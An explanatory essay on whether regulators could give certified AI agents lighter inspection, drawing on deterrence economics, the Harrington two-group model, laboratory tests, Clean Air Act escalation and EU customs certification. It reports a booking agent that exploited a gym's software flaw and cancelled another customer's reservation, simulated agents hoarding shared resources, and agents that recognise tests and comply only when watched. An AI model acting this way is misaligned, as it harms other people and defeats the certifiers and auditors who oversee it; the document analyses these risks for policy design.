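# Lighter Enforcement for Certified AI Agents: Precedents, Design and Gaming

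## Why regulators inspect some parties less than others

No public authority has enough inspectors to check everything, so many check some parties less than others. Customs services open fewer shipments from traders they have vetted, airports send vetted passengers through quicker checks, and aviation authorities let some manufacturers sign off parts of their own aircraft. The vetted parties form a certified tier, a group that inspectors check less often because its members hold a certificate. Regulators could extend the same treatment to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for someone, such as booking, buying or negotiating.

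### The appointment-booking example

Suppose a city's hospitals offer appointments online and many patients send AI agents to book them. Each agent is loyal to its client, meaning it pursues only that client's interests. A rule forbids holding slots that the client will not use. An agent that breaks the rule by holding both a Tuesday and a Thursday slot gives its client a useful choice, but it prevents another patient from booking the slot the client won't use.

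Say there are 60 appointment slots in a week and 40 patients who each need one. If every patient's agent holds one slot, all 40 patients see a doctor and 20 slots are left over. If every agent tries to hold two, the first 30 agents take all 60 slots and the other ten patients get none, while 30 slots go unused unless the agents release them in time. Every agent did its best for its own client, but the patients as a group are worse off. An agent that expects slots to run out also has more reason to take a spare early, which makes the shortage worse.

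*Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reported in October that Zocdoc, an American online scheduling company, had opened its booking platform to AI agents after agent traffic there had grown nearly 30-fold since July. Agents must register and get the patient's consent before they book or cancel. Consent protects the patient an agent represents, but not other patients who then find the calendar full. Appointments are already scarce. In a press release, Zocdoc (2026) put the average American wait to see a doctor at more than 31 days, though it has an interest in the figure because it sells a faster route. Hospitals are still deciding how to respond to patients' agents. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems must either block them or build their own, according to *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment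 scheduling* (Bruce, 2026).

Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* describes a small case of the harm at a gym in Australia. A man asked his agent for a place in a morning class. By his account, the agent exploited a flaw in the booking software to reserve the class months ahead, which the gym does not allow, and also cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list. This moved the man from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to undo this, but it could not.

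*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents competed for limited computing power and received a report each round on how much had been given out. Some agents still refused to lower their requests and left others to cut back. Rewriting the agents' instructions reduced the problem but did not end it. Agents that run on the same model may also cause problems because they can react to a message in the same way at the same time. In the road-choice experiments of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), all-human groups split almost evenly between the roads, whereas agents that had all received the same warning avoided a road that was in fact emptier. Similarly, a notice that Thursday appointments are running out could lead thousands of booking agents to request the same few slots.

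*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group, but concedes that none of the studies it relies on first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned (acting as people intended). Some of the trouble in such experiments may therefore come from faulty agents. The booking arithmetic holds even when no agent is faulty, as long as each serves only its own client.

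### Certifying disposition and auditing conduct

The hospitals have two remedies. The first is disposition certification, a finding that an agent or firm tends to behave well even when it could gain by misbehaving. The finding is made before or apart from everyday use. A certifier (a public authority or a licensed private body) might run the agent through mock booking systems in which slots are scarce and the client is anxious, and record whether it books a spare slot. The second is conduct auditing, which checks what an agent or firm actually did against the rules. An auditor would sample real bookings and look up which slots the patient used, which the agent released, and how late it released them.

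A certifier can go wrong because good behaviour in a test has more than one possible cause. An agent might leave the spare slot alone because it gives weight to other patients, or because it has recognised the test. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not show which disposition produced them. *Norms at a Price* (2026) warns that an agent that complies only when somebody might catch it will pass every test it recognises, and that developers who reward the appearance of compliance will get agents that are better at appearing compliant. *Governance by Design* (2026) adds that real conditions differ from test conditions and that no test covers everything, and concludes that entry tests need continuous monitoring alongside them.

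These arguments from principle show that a certificate cannot amount to proof, but they do not measure how often certifiers err. A certificate can still be informative. Even *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), which argues against relying on dispositions, accepts that a good disposition makes compliance highly probable, and that probability helps a regulator decide where to send inspectors. A harder problem for the booking case is that certifiers usually test one agent at a time. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that failures caused by interaction do not always show up when evaluators look at each agent alone. An agent may take a spare slot only once other agents have made slots scarce, and a certifier who never creates that scarcity will not find out.

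Auditors have different blind spots. They check only a fraction of the bookings, and only after the slot has gone to waste. They also struggle to judge intent, because a patient who recovers on Wednesday and cancels leaves the same record as a patient whose agent never meant to use the slot. An auditor who checks only the written rule will also pass harmful conduct that the rule allows, such as booking an appointment that the client attends but does not need. *Smart Enforcement* (Blanc and Faure, 2018) cites an older version of this complaint from the regulation scholars Bardach and Kagan, that an inspector who faithfully enforces every regulation in a factory may miss a more serious danger that the regulations don't cover.

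*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* favours a third remedy for the most important rules, which is to make violations impossible. The gym's software could have blocked customers from cancelling each other's bookings, and a hospital's software could refuse a second hold for the same patient. Where this works, it is better than the other two remedies. But a limit in one hospital's software does not stop an agent from holding slots at five other hospitals, and a strict limit shuts out the patient who really needs two appointments. Certificates and audits have to cover the cases where a software limit can be avoided or would be too strict.

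### When complying pays

Auditing deters an operator, the person or firm that runs an agent and answers for what it does, only if being caught costs enough. The economist Gary Becker gave this reasoning its modern form in 1968 in *Crime and Punishment*, which starts from the premise that obedience to the law does not come for granted. A self-interested operator compares the gain from a violation with the fine it expects to pay, and the expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If *p* is the audit rate (the probability that an inspector examines a given action or period of activity), *F* the fine and *G* the gain, the operator complies when

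*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

Suppose a spare slot is worth 10 to the operator and the fine is 50. The audit rate must then be at least 10/50, or 20%, for the expected fine to cancel the gain from a violation. At an audit rate of 10%, the expected fine is only 5, so the operator gains an average of 5 per violation.

This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every violation they examine. If they mistake half of the wasted holds for innocent cancellations, the audit rate has to double to 40%. A larger fine lowers the required rate, and with a fine of 500, an audit rate of 2% would be enough. In theory, a very large fine is always cheaper than more inspectors, but regulators are reluctant to impose one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on inspections, says sanctions should be strong enough to outweigh the profit from a violation, but warns that inspectors who have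 only very severe penalties available, such as closing the business, will rarely impose them.

Not every operator calculates this way. Blanc and Faure cite research that finds many violations of environmental rules come from ignorance, which fines alone don't correct. They also list reasons to comply that are unrelated to fines, including moral values, the habits of peers and respect for the authority. An operator with enough of these reasons complies even if it is never audited. The regulator needs the 20% audit rate to keep an operator with none of them compliant, and it usually does not know which kind of operator it is dealing with.

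### Selection and incentive

Auditing 20% of 1,000 daily bookings means 200 audits a day, and perhaps most of those bookings were in order. Regulators have two reasons to inspect certified operators less, and they rest on different assumptions.

One reason is selection. If certified operators really do break the rule less often, inspectors find more violations by checking other operators. Suppose an authority audits 200 of 1,000 bookings, and certified operators make 600 of them. Auditing certified bookings at 5% takes 30 audits and leaves 170 for the other 400 bookings, whose audit rate rises from 20% to 42.5% with no additional audits. This helps even if nobody changes their behaviour. Official advice relies heavily on this argument. The OECD recommends that the frequency of inspections be proportional to risk. Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators* summarises the 2005 Hampton review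 of British regulators, which aimed to end unnecessary inspections of less risky businesses so that inspectors could go "where they can do most good". Blanc and Faure note that regulators often treat past behaviour as a predictor of present compliance.

The other reason is to give operators an incentive to comply. Fewer inspections mean less delay and paperwork, which makes the certificate valuable, so an operator that could lose it risks more than a fine. Suppose certified status is worth 150 to an operator, and a proven violation leads to revocation, which ends that status and returns the operator to ordinary inspection. The operator then stands to lose 200, including the fine, if an auditor catches a violation, and an audit rate of 5% is enough to offset a gain of 10.

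Selection and incentive produce different results when the certifier makes a mistake. Suppose an operator that cares only about money talks its way into the certified tier. If the authority never revokes certificates, a 5% audit rate and a fine of 50 give an expected fine of 2.5 against a gain of 10, so the operator will hold spare slots all day. Selection alone therefore depends on the certifier's judgement. If the authority does revoke certificates, the same operator complies to keep its status. But this incentive doesn't work on an operator that plans to shut down next month, because it does not value next year's status.

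The incentive's effect in practice is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argued that rewards work less well in regulation than in markets. He reasoned that nobody can challenge a regulator's power the way competitors can challenge a firm's position in most markets, so firms are more likely to put their effort into gaming the system. He judged punishment the more useful tool. Britain's Environment Agency, in an evidence review that covered approaches to regulating "good performers", found relatively little literature that rigorously assessed what works.

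### Responsive regulation

Braithwaite's doubts about rewards carry some weight, because he helped to found the school of thought that supports lighter enforcement for good behaviour. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that enforcement should depend on how the regulated party behaves and what motivates it. They disagreed both with those who held that firms obey only under threat of tough sanctions and with those who relied on persuasion. Braithwaite had spent years watching inspectors at work in nursing homes and interviewing executives in industries such as coal mining and pharmaceuticals, and he thought both camps were half right. Some nursing homes agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, while other businesses took advantage of any inspector who presumed good faith. A policy of pure persuasion is open to exploitation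 by firms motivated by money, while one built mostly on punishment insults conscientious firms and keeps inspectors in court when they could be inspecting mines.

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer draws on game theory, particularly the work of the political scientist John Scholz, who had modelled regulation as a repeated game between inspector and firm. In this tit-for-tat strategy, the regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, then cooperates again once it complies. To make the punishment believable, the regulator needs a series of increasingly severe sanctions, which Ayres and Braithwaite drew as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with persuasion. A firm that does not respond gets a warning letter, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, then a temporary suspension of its licence, and at the top it loses the licence permanently. They conceded that persuasion fails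 with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once. An operator that registers a booking agent under a new name every week would be in that position unless the hospitals could link the names.

A certified tier departs from this scheme in two ways. It reserves cooperation for parties that have passed some vetting, whereas tit-for-tat offers it to everyone at the outset. Also, the pyramid is mainly a guide to responding to violations already found and offers little guidance on whom to visit. The OECD accordingly lists inspection frequency and responsive regulation as separate principles. Baldwin and Black (2008) raised a related point in *Really responsive regulation*, asking what such theories offer a regulator that struggles to detect violations and deploy its staff.

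In their fieldwork, Ayres and Braithwaite also found that the same firm could look like an unscrupulous profit-maker one month and a responsible citizen the next, and that people on both sides tended to behave at their best during an inspection. They took this as a reason to give everyone a first chance. It is equally a reason to doubt that a certifier can judge a firm's usual disposition from how it behaves during an inspection.

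### What the certificate attaches to

When a certificate attaches to a person, such as a traveller, that person's record and habits carry over from one encounter to the next, and whoever misbehaves loses the status. A certificate held by a firm, such as an importer, is less closely tied to the people acting under it, because staff and owners change while the certificate stays in force. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a regulator's view that one manager at a company needs tough treatment from the start, while a colleague on the same desk will cooperate to resolve problems.

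A product certificate, such as one for a type of aircraft, covers a design and every unit that matches it. Products have no motives, so incentives can only work through the maker. Copies of a piece of software are also alike, but its developer can change it overnight. *Governance by Design* proposes to grade the add-on skills that agents can download from a directory called ClawHub as certified, community or unverified, after security analysis, trial runs in a sealed environment and a check on where the code came from. These grades would cover what the software does and who wrote it, not anyone's disposition.

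A booking agent's behavior depends on the company that trains the underlying model, the operator that adds instructions and tools, and the patient who makes the request. If the certifier vets the model and ten thousand agents run on it, one mistake by the certifier affects all ten thousand. An operator can also invalidate a correct finding about the model by adding a single instruction, such as telling the agent to always book a backup appointment. Certifying the operator gives the status to the party that pays the fine, but the certifier must then decide which of the operator's agents, and which versions of them, the certificate covers.

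## The two-group inspection model and the tests of it

The threat of losing a certificate deters its holder only if ordinary inspection is noticeably worse than the lighter kind. The economist Winston Harrington built the standard model of that threat in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) to explain a puzzle later named after him. As *Regulatory dealing* describes it, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and when it does, the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. Firms still comply a good part of the time, which the basic deterrence condition cannot explain.

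Harrington's answer was that firms consider more than the next fine. After an inspector catches a firm in violation, the regulator watches it more closely, and the firm then complies partly to end that closer watch. Tax economists had worked on this idea before him. Landsberger and Meilijson (1982) proposed penalties for income tax evasion that depend on the taxpayer's standing with the authority, and Greenberg (1984), in *Avoiding Tax Avoidance*, sorted taxpayers into three groups, with no way out of the worst one. Harrington's version has two groups and suits rules whose fines are limited by law. Many American states, for example, cap fines for environmental violations at amounts such as $5,000 a day.

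*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of the same puzzle. The agency may overlook violations in some contexts to get better compliance in others. If so, movement between groups matters less than Harrington thought.

### How the model works

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out the model before testing it. Every party is in either a light group, which auditors check rarely, or a heavy group, which they check often and where they may also fine violators more. In each period, a party either pays the cost of complying or violates the rule and hopes to escape an audit. The model assumes that auditors never make mistakes.

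If auditors catch a party in the light group violating, it moves to the heavy group. A party that passes an audit in the heavy group has some chance of moving back. A party that violates in the heavy group, or isn't audited, stays there. Each party knows these probabilities and chooses whatever costs it least over the long run.

Suppose complying costs a party 10 a month and the fine is 50 in both groups. Auditors check 5% of the light group and 25% of the heavy group each month. A party that passes an audit in the heavy group has a 40% chance of returning to the light group, so a party that complies in the heavy group has a 25% × 40%, or 10%, chance of leaving it each month. The discount factor is 0.95, so a cost next month counts for 95% as much as the same cost today.

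Suppose the party violates in the light group and complies in the heavy one. Let *L* be its total discounted cost if it starts in the light group and *H* its total if it starts in the heavy group. Then

*L* = 2.5 + 0.95 × (0.95 × *L* + 0.05 × *H*)

*H* = 10 + 0.95 × (0.90 × *H* + 0.10 × *L*)

The 2.5 is the expected fine in the light group (5% of 50), and the 10 is the cost of complying in the heavy group. The brackets average over the groups the party could be in next month. Solving the two equations gives *L* = 87.0 and *H* = 126.0. The same method gives the costs of the other three strategies.

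| Strategy | Cost if starting in the light group | Cost if starting in the heavy group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 200 | 200 |
| Violate in the light group, comply in the heavy group | 87.0 | 126.0 |
| Always violate | 147.4 | 250 |
| Comply in the light group, violate in the heavy group | 200 | 250 |

Whichever group a party starts in, violating in the light group and complying in the heavy one costs it least. A party that does this has a 5% chance each month of leaving the light group and a 10% chance of leaving the heavy one. It therefore spends about 20 months in the light group for every 10 in the heavy one, or a third of its time under heavy inspection. With many such parties, compliance is 33%. The average audit rate is two thirds of 5% plus one third of 25%, or 11.7%. If auditors instead checked everyone at 11.7%, the expected fine would be 5.83 against a compliance cost of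 10, and nobody would comply.

### Where the leverage comes from

Uniform auditing is a weak benchmark, though. With the same number of audits, the regulator could pick 58% of the parties, audit them at a 20% rate permanently and never audit the rest. Compliance would then be 58%, well above the 33% from moving parties between groups. But this would let the other 42% violate the rules indefinitely, which no regulator could defend in public.

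The example illustrates leverage poorly because the expected fine in the heavy group is 12.5, already more than the 10 that compliance costs. The party would therefore comply there even with no prospect of returning to the light group. Economists use the word leverage only for cases in which a party complies even though compliance costs more than the expected fine.

Leverage appears in the same example when compliance costs 20. The expected fine of 12.5 is now less than that cost, but a place in the light group is worth about 91 more to the party than a place in the heavy group. Complying gives the party a 10% chance of that gain next month, which is worth 8.6 after discounting. The avoided fine and the chance of moving are together worth 21.1, which is more than the cost of complying. Compliance therefore stays at 33% with the same audits. A regulator that used a fixed split would have to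 audit each chosen party at 40%, so the same budget would make only 29% of all parties comply.

The effect ends at a compliance cost of about 22. Above that, a party violates in both groups and stays in the heavy group for good. A party whose compliance cost is below 2.5 always complies, because even the light group's expected fine is higher than that.

### Violations in the trusted group

In the worked example, every violation happens in the light group, among the parties the regulator trusts most, while the parties under suspicion obey the rule. Cason and Gangadharan call this ironic. It would be worse in a certified tier, because the certificate would identify exactly the parties currently breaking the rule.

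This happens because the light group is attractive only to a party that cheats. Audits in the model cost a compliant party nothing and the light group has no perks, so a party that always complies pays 200 in either group and has no reason to prefer one. For the violating party, the light group is worth 39 more than the heavy group (126 minus 87), all of it from being able to cheat cheaply. A 5% chance of paying a fine of 50 now and losing 39 next month is an expected loss of about 4.4, which is too small to deter a party from saving 10 by cheating.

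Status deters more when honest parties value it too, as they would if the heavy group also brought delays and paperwork. The party in the example would comply in the light group as well only if good standing were worth about 158 to it. This requires an extra burden in the heavy group of about 23 a month, more than twice the cost of complying with the rule. Customs delays might be that expensive for some importers. For a party with little to lose from delay, the regulator would have to raise the inspection floor (the lowest rate of random inspection that trusted parties face) to 20%, the rate that deters without any help from status.

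Audits always find a violation in the light group and never find one in the heavy group, so a regulator that measures its success by violations found would move inspectors to the light group. If it moved enough of them to make the audit rates equal, compliance would drop to zero. The scheme works only if inspectors keep auditing the heavy group, even though they expect those parties to pass.

The model assumes that commitment. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a reason to value it. He studied an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and faces someone who wants to break the rules. When neither side can commit, both act at random and some violations go ahead while inspections remain. When the inspector can commit to a randomised schedule, the other side acts legally until the inspections run out. The inspection probabilities are the same in both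 cases, so the inspector gains only from being committed to them.

Friesen (2003) drew a different conclusion from the fact that everyone in the light group violates. Audits there serve mainly to move parties into the heavy group, and a lottery can do that without audits. In her scheme, auditors never visit the light group, and each party in it faces a fixed chance of transfer regardless of its behavior. With a 5% chance of transfer, the example would need an average audit rate of only 8.3% to get the same 33% compliance. However, a firm that had behaved perfectly could lose its good standing by chance.

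### When some parties are well disposed

Every party in the example is purely calculating, but a certifier hopes that many applicants are not. Suppose that some parties always comply, whatever the cost. If auditors make no mistakes, these parties never leave the light group once they are in it, and any that start in the heavy group eventually move to the light one. The calculating parties keep moving between the groups as before. The table shows the resulting steady state, with the same audit rates and fines.

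| Well-disposed parties | Violation rate in the light group | Overall compliance | Average audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% | 11.7% |
| Half | 40% | 67% | 8.3% |
| Nine in ten | 7% | 93% | 5.7% |

All the violations still occur in the light group, but the well-disposed parties there dilute them. The regulator also needs fewer audits, because well-disposed parties are in the light group, where audits are rare. Uniform auditing at the same average rates would get 50% compliance in the second row and 90% in the third, all of it from parties that would have complied anyway. Moving parties between groups therefore adds about 17 percentage points of compliance when half the parties are calculating and about 3 when a tenth are. In the third row, most compliance comes from good dispositions and very little from the threat of demotion.

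Audits in this model can also show which kind of party the regulator is dealing with. If auditors never err, a violation found in the light group proves that the party is a calculating one. A clean audit in the heavy group doesn't distinguish the two kinds, because both comply there, yet it is what returns a party to the light group. A regulator could use what it has learned by making that return depend on something a calculating party would not do, or by no longer allowing it after repeated offences.

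Greenberg's scheme adds a third group, which parties can never leave and in which they are inspected every period. Cason and Gangadharan note that adding this group can cut violations dramatically compared with a two-group scheme, but that it fails if auditors sometimes accuse the innocent. False findings eventually put every party in the third group, and the authority ends up inspecting everyone in every period. A two-group scheme tolerates such errors better because parties can leave the heavy group. In the worked example, if auditors wrongly failed 2% of the compliant parties they examined, a well-disposed party would spend only about 1% of its time there.

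Parties differ in their costs as well as their dispositions, and the regulator usually knows neither. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration under asymmetric information*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and may not hold without them. In the example, parties with a compliance cost of 30 would end up in the heavy group and stay there, continuing to violate and using up audits that never change their behavior. The regulator might see all these violators in the heavy group and conclude that its trusted group was complying.

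### Laboratory tests

Researchers have trouble testing the model on real firms because nobody knows what uninspected firms did, but in a laboratory they can see every choice. An early tax-reporting experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) compared random audits at a 5% rate with rules under which detected cheating triggered further audits. When the extra audits covered future years, participants could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods. Audits of past years worked better because reporting honestly later did not hide earlier cheating. Regulators can audit past behavior only where records survive. Tax returns do, but an inspector usually cannot measure what a factory emitted last spring.

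*The Good, the Bad and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) kept closer to Harrington's model. It compared his scheme with Friesen's lottery version and with simple random auditing, using one compliance cost and one set of audit rates for each rule. Participants chose between "Option A" and "Option B", so that words like "violate" would not influence them. Under Harrington's scheme, they complied 12% of the time in the light group and 75% in the heavy group. Friesen's version needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Neither was best on every measure, because more compliance required more audits.

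Cason and Gangadharan varied the incentives much more widely. Their 114 participants, undergraduates at Purdue University, each made 61 choices between complying and violating. Participants in the light group faced a 20% chance of an audit and a fine of 50 experimental dollars if it found a violation. In the heavy group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. Complying cost 100, 200 or 375, and a participant who passed an audit in the heavy group had either a 10% or a 90% chance of returning to the light group. Each sequence of choices had a 90% chance of continuing after each period, which gave participants the same reason to think ahead as a discount factor of 0.9.

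The model predicts that nobody in the light group complies at any of these costs, and participants violated the rule between 73% and 93% of the time. Light auditing was enough to get 83% compliance in a separate baseline condition, where compliance cost only 7, less than the expected fine of 10. The results were less clear-cut in the heavy group, where the expected fine was 150.

| Compliance cost | Compliance in the heavy group, 10% chance of return | Compliance in the heavy group, 90% chance of return |
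|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% (model predicts 100%) | 82% (model predicts 100%) |
| 200 | 51% (model predicts 0%) | 63% (model predicts 100%) |
| 375 | 19% (model predicts 0%) | 36% (model predicts 0%) |

The middle row is the test of leverage, because compliance there costs more than the expected fine. According to the model, raising the chance of return from 10% to 90% should increase compliance from 0% to 100%. Compliance rose from 51% to 63%, which is statistically significant but far less than predicted. A higher chance of return also raised compliance in the bottom row, where the model predicts that nobody will comply.

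Participants came closer to the prediction as they learned how the scheme worked. In the later sequences of the leverage condition (a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return), compliance rose to 71% in the heavy group and fell to 4% in the light group.

Cason and Gangadharan explain the blurred results with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. The probability of choosing a strategy with expected payoff *U* is proportional to exp(*U*/*μ*), where a larger *μ* means more random choice. Take a participant in the heavy group with a compliance cost of 100 and a 10% chance of return. Always complying is worth 3,000, always violating 2,500, and violating only in the light group about 3,125. With *μ* set to 976, the value that best fits the whole experiment, the formula predicts a 22% chance of a violation, which matches the observed rate.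 Its largest error across all the treatments was 14%. The estimated *μ* fell from 1,144 in the early sequences to 747 in the later ones, as expected if people were learning.

A regulator trying to spend as little as possible on inspections would set audit rates so that parties in the heavy group only just prefer to comply. Cason and Gangadharan's model of error implies that such parties would comply only about half of the time, so a scheme for real people needs audit rates with a margin above that minimum.

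The experiment reveals little about good dispositions because none of its participants were committed compliers. Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time. This is unsurprising, because breaking a rule in a laboratory hurts nobody, and the heavier fine was worth 20 cents at 1,500 experimental dollars to the US dollar. The wording seems not to have mattered much. Cason and Gangadharan used the plain terms "comply" and "violate", and compliance in their leverage condition was 11% in the light group and 63% in the heavy one, not far from what Clark, Friesen and Muller found with neutral labels.

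### Escalating enforcement of the US Clean Air Act

Regulators do escalate in practice. Helland (1998) found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for a quarter or two after finding a violation. Eckert (2004) found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations only slightly. Neither study could measure the overall value of escalation, which requires estimating how firms would behave without it.

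*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) gives such an estimate for air pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA can designate a plant a high priority violator, which brings more inspections and larger fines. The paper's 2019 draft follows an oil refinery in Texas through the system. In 2011 a valve that should have been open was shut, pressure built up in a pipeline, and the resulting leak released benzene and other pollutants from an unauthorised source. The refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it had a small release similar to earlier ones, but its status doubled the fine. After two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment, it returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

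Blundell and colleagues used records on most industrial plants in the heavily polluting sectors, with more than 2.5 million quarterly observations of individual plants. No record shows how much plants dislike each action regulators take against them, so the researchers inferred this from investment decisions. Enforcement varies between regions and industries, so investing in cleaner equipment spares some plants much more trouble than others. How readily plants invest therefore shows how much that trouble matters to them. The researchers then used these estimates to simulate how the same plants would act under different rules.

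Without escalation, pollution damage would be an estimated 164% higher if regulators collected the same total in fines. To keep damage at its current level, they would have to raise fines by an estimated 519%. The 2019 draft put these figures at 267% and over 600%, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on how the model is specified, but all the estimates show a large benefit from escalation. Making the fines escalate more steeply than they already do would achieve little more, according to the draft.

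These results come from simulations, and no one has removed escalation in practice to test them. The simulated change made fines equal for ordinary and high priority violators, which is narrower than abolishing the two groups. It therefore measures the value of treating the worst offenders more harshly, whereas a regulator with a certified tier is deciding how leniently to treat the best performers.

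The American system differs from Harrington's model in two ways that help it. A plant leaves high priority status by fixing its violations, often with expensive equipment that stays in place afterwards, while a party in Harrington's heavy group needs only a clean audit to leave and can start violating again the same day. Plants also dislike scrutiny itself, whereas a compliant party in Harrington's model doesn't mind being inspected. In the simpler of the draft's two models, in which all plants share the same costs, an inspection is as unwelcome as a fine of $8,200, and a quarter as a high priority violator is as unwelcome as a fine of $10,900. Even a compliant plant therefore has good reason to stay out of the heavy group.

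This may be why the American records differ from the laboratory results. From 2007 to 2013, violations were most frequent among high priority violators and least frequent among plants in good standing, the reverse of what Harrington's model predicts for calculating firms. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors visited the plants in good standing least, so more of their violations may have gone unnoticed, and because a plant with faulty equipment keeps violating until it can make repairs. Still, nothing in the records suggests that plants treated good standing as permission to pollute.

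### Firms that report their own violations

Escalation sorts firms by the violations that inspectors find. Firms can also report violations themselves. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces penalties for firms that systematically monitor their own compliance and disclose the violations they discover. A regulator could treat such a disclosure as a sign of good character and inspect the firm less.

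Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from firms that disclosed violations. Those firms then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short conclude that the relief was warranted. This is the most encouraging evidence for lighter inspection in this literature, because the firms improved under less scrutiny, whereas in Harrington's model they would have cheated.

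Toffel and Short theorise that self-disclosure might work because a voluntary act separates good firms from bad only if bad firms find it too burdensome to imitate. Adopting a code of conduct or joining most government voluntary programmes demands very little, and a review they cite found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did no better than non-participants. Regulators make this worse when they remove demanding requirements to attract members. Admitting a violation to the authority that can punish it is riskier, so it should reveal more about the firm. However, disclosures under the Audit Policy more often concerned reporting failures, such as late forms, than emissions, and a firm risks little by admitting those.

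The good results may also hold for only some firms. In the 2008 draft by Toffel and Short, facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less, which the draft calls an "inspection holiday". When Toffel and Short divided the facilities by their past record, they found that both effects were strong among those with clean records, but found no evidence of either among those with poor ones. On that evidence, disclosure could not substitute for a good record.

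Firms chose whether to disclose, so the improvement may have come from managers who were already cleaning up. This hardly matters for selecting firms, which requires only a sign that predicts good conduct, but it is a serious problem for incentives. If a reward for disclosing attracts firms with no plans to clean up, disclosure will predict good conduct less reliably. Fewer inspections also mean fewer chances to find violations, which can make a compliance record look better than it is, although a toxic release is harder to overlook than a missing document.

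Short's later research suggests that firms that police themselves still need to be watched. *Virtue or Else*, her article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes results from hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Firms that committed to police themselves complied better, but only under certain conditions, and watching those firms was more effective for regulators than warning them.

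## Customs: Authorised Economic Operators

Customs services run certified tiers on a very large scale. Goods worth about €241,000 cross the European Union's external border every second, and in 2020 traders with the status of Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) took part in 74% of the EU's imports and 83% of its exports. By law, customs officers must inspect these traders less than others. The programme started in 2008 with 512 certified traders and had 18,210 by 2022.

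These figures come from *Authorised Economic Operators* (Special Report 13/2023), the first audit of the programme by the EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors (2023). The auditors visited customs services in Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, and sent a survey to every certified trader registered in the EU. They concluded that the programme helps legitimate trade and makes supply chains safer, but found that countries applied it unevenly and nobody measured its results properly.

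The idea comes from the SAFE Framework of Standards, which the World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body, adopted in 2005. At the time, governments feared that terrorists would hide weapons in ordinary freight. The framework encourages customs services to cooperate and to form partnerships with firms, in which firms that secure their part of the supply chain get easier treatment at the border. Each country writes its own rules for these partnerships.

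### What a trader has to show

Any business established in the EU can apply if its work involves customs, including importers, exporters, manufacturers, carriers, warehouse keepers and customs agents. A firm can hold one or both of two certificates. One gives easier access to simplified customs procedures, and the other covers security and safety.

Both kinds of certificate require a clean record on customs and tax rules, good commercial and transport records, and enough money to meet the firm's obligations. The certificate for simplified procedures also requires competence or professional qualifications in customs work, while the security certificate requires protected premises and cargo. Only the clean record gives much indication of whether a firm is inclined to comply. The other criteria show that it is able to, which is still useful because a firm with orderly books and trained staff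 makes fewer honest mistakes.

The record check covers the firm, the people who control it and the employee responsible for customs matters. It excludes anyone who has committed serious or repeated infringements, but EU law does not define either term. The European Court of Auditors found that each of the five countries interpreted them differently. Bulgaria treated a customs infringement as serious if the fine exceeded 25,000 leva, and infringements as repeated only if they were similar and less than a year apart. The Netherlands required a crime punishable by at least four years in prison. Denmark, Ireland and Spain decided case by case. Ildikó Gáll-Pelcz, who led the audit, warned that traders in some countries might gain an advantage over those in others (*Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn*, The Irish Times, 2023).

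Customs authorities have 120 days to decide on an application, and they audit the applicant first. They must also consult their counterparts in other member states about the applicant's activities there. If a consulted authority does not answer within 80 days, the law treats the criteria as met. Authorities in 15 countries failed to answer 94 of 1,071 such requests, or 9%. One country could therefore certify an applicant without learning of an offence known to another country's customs service.

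The European Court of Auditors examined five applications in each country and found no major problems with the audits. However, several customs authorities told it that vague guidance on infringements had sometimes let traders obtain AEO status even though they had probably committed serious or repeated infringements.

### Monitoring, suspension and revocation

After certifying a trader, customs must keep checking that it meets the criteria. In the cases the auditors examined, each authority's monitoring plan included a security visit at least every three years. Some plans left out the visits that EU guidelines recommend for the other criteria, such as record-keeping.

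When officials find a problem, they usually discuss it with the trader and agree on a correction and a deadline. If the trader does not comply, officials can inspect it more often for a while before suspending its status. A suspended trader keeps its certificate only if it solves the problem. This follows the order of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

The scheme works less well for firms with branches abroad. A branch that is not a separate company shares the parent firm's certificate, so customs in the country where it operates should immediately report the branch's offences to the authority that issued the certificate. The auditors found that this was not happening in the countries they visited. The issuing authority never heard of customs and tax infringements at the branches, so it had no reason to reconsider the certificate.

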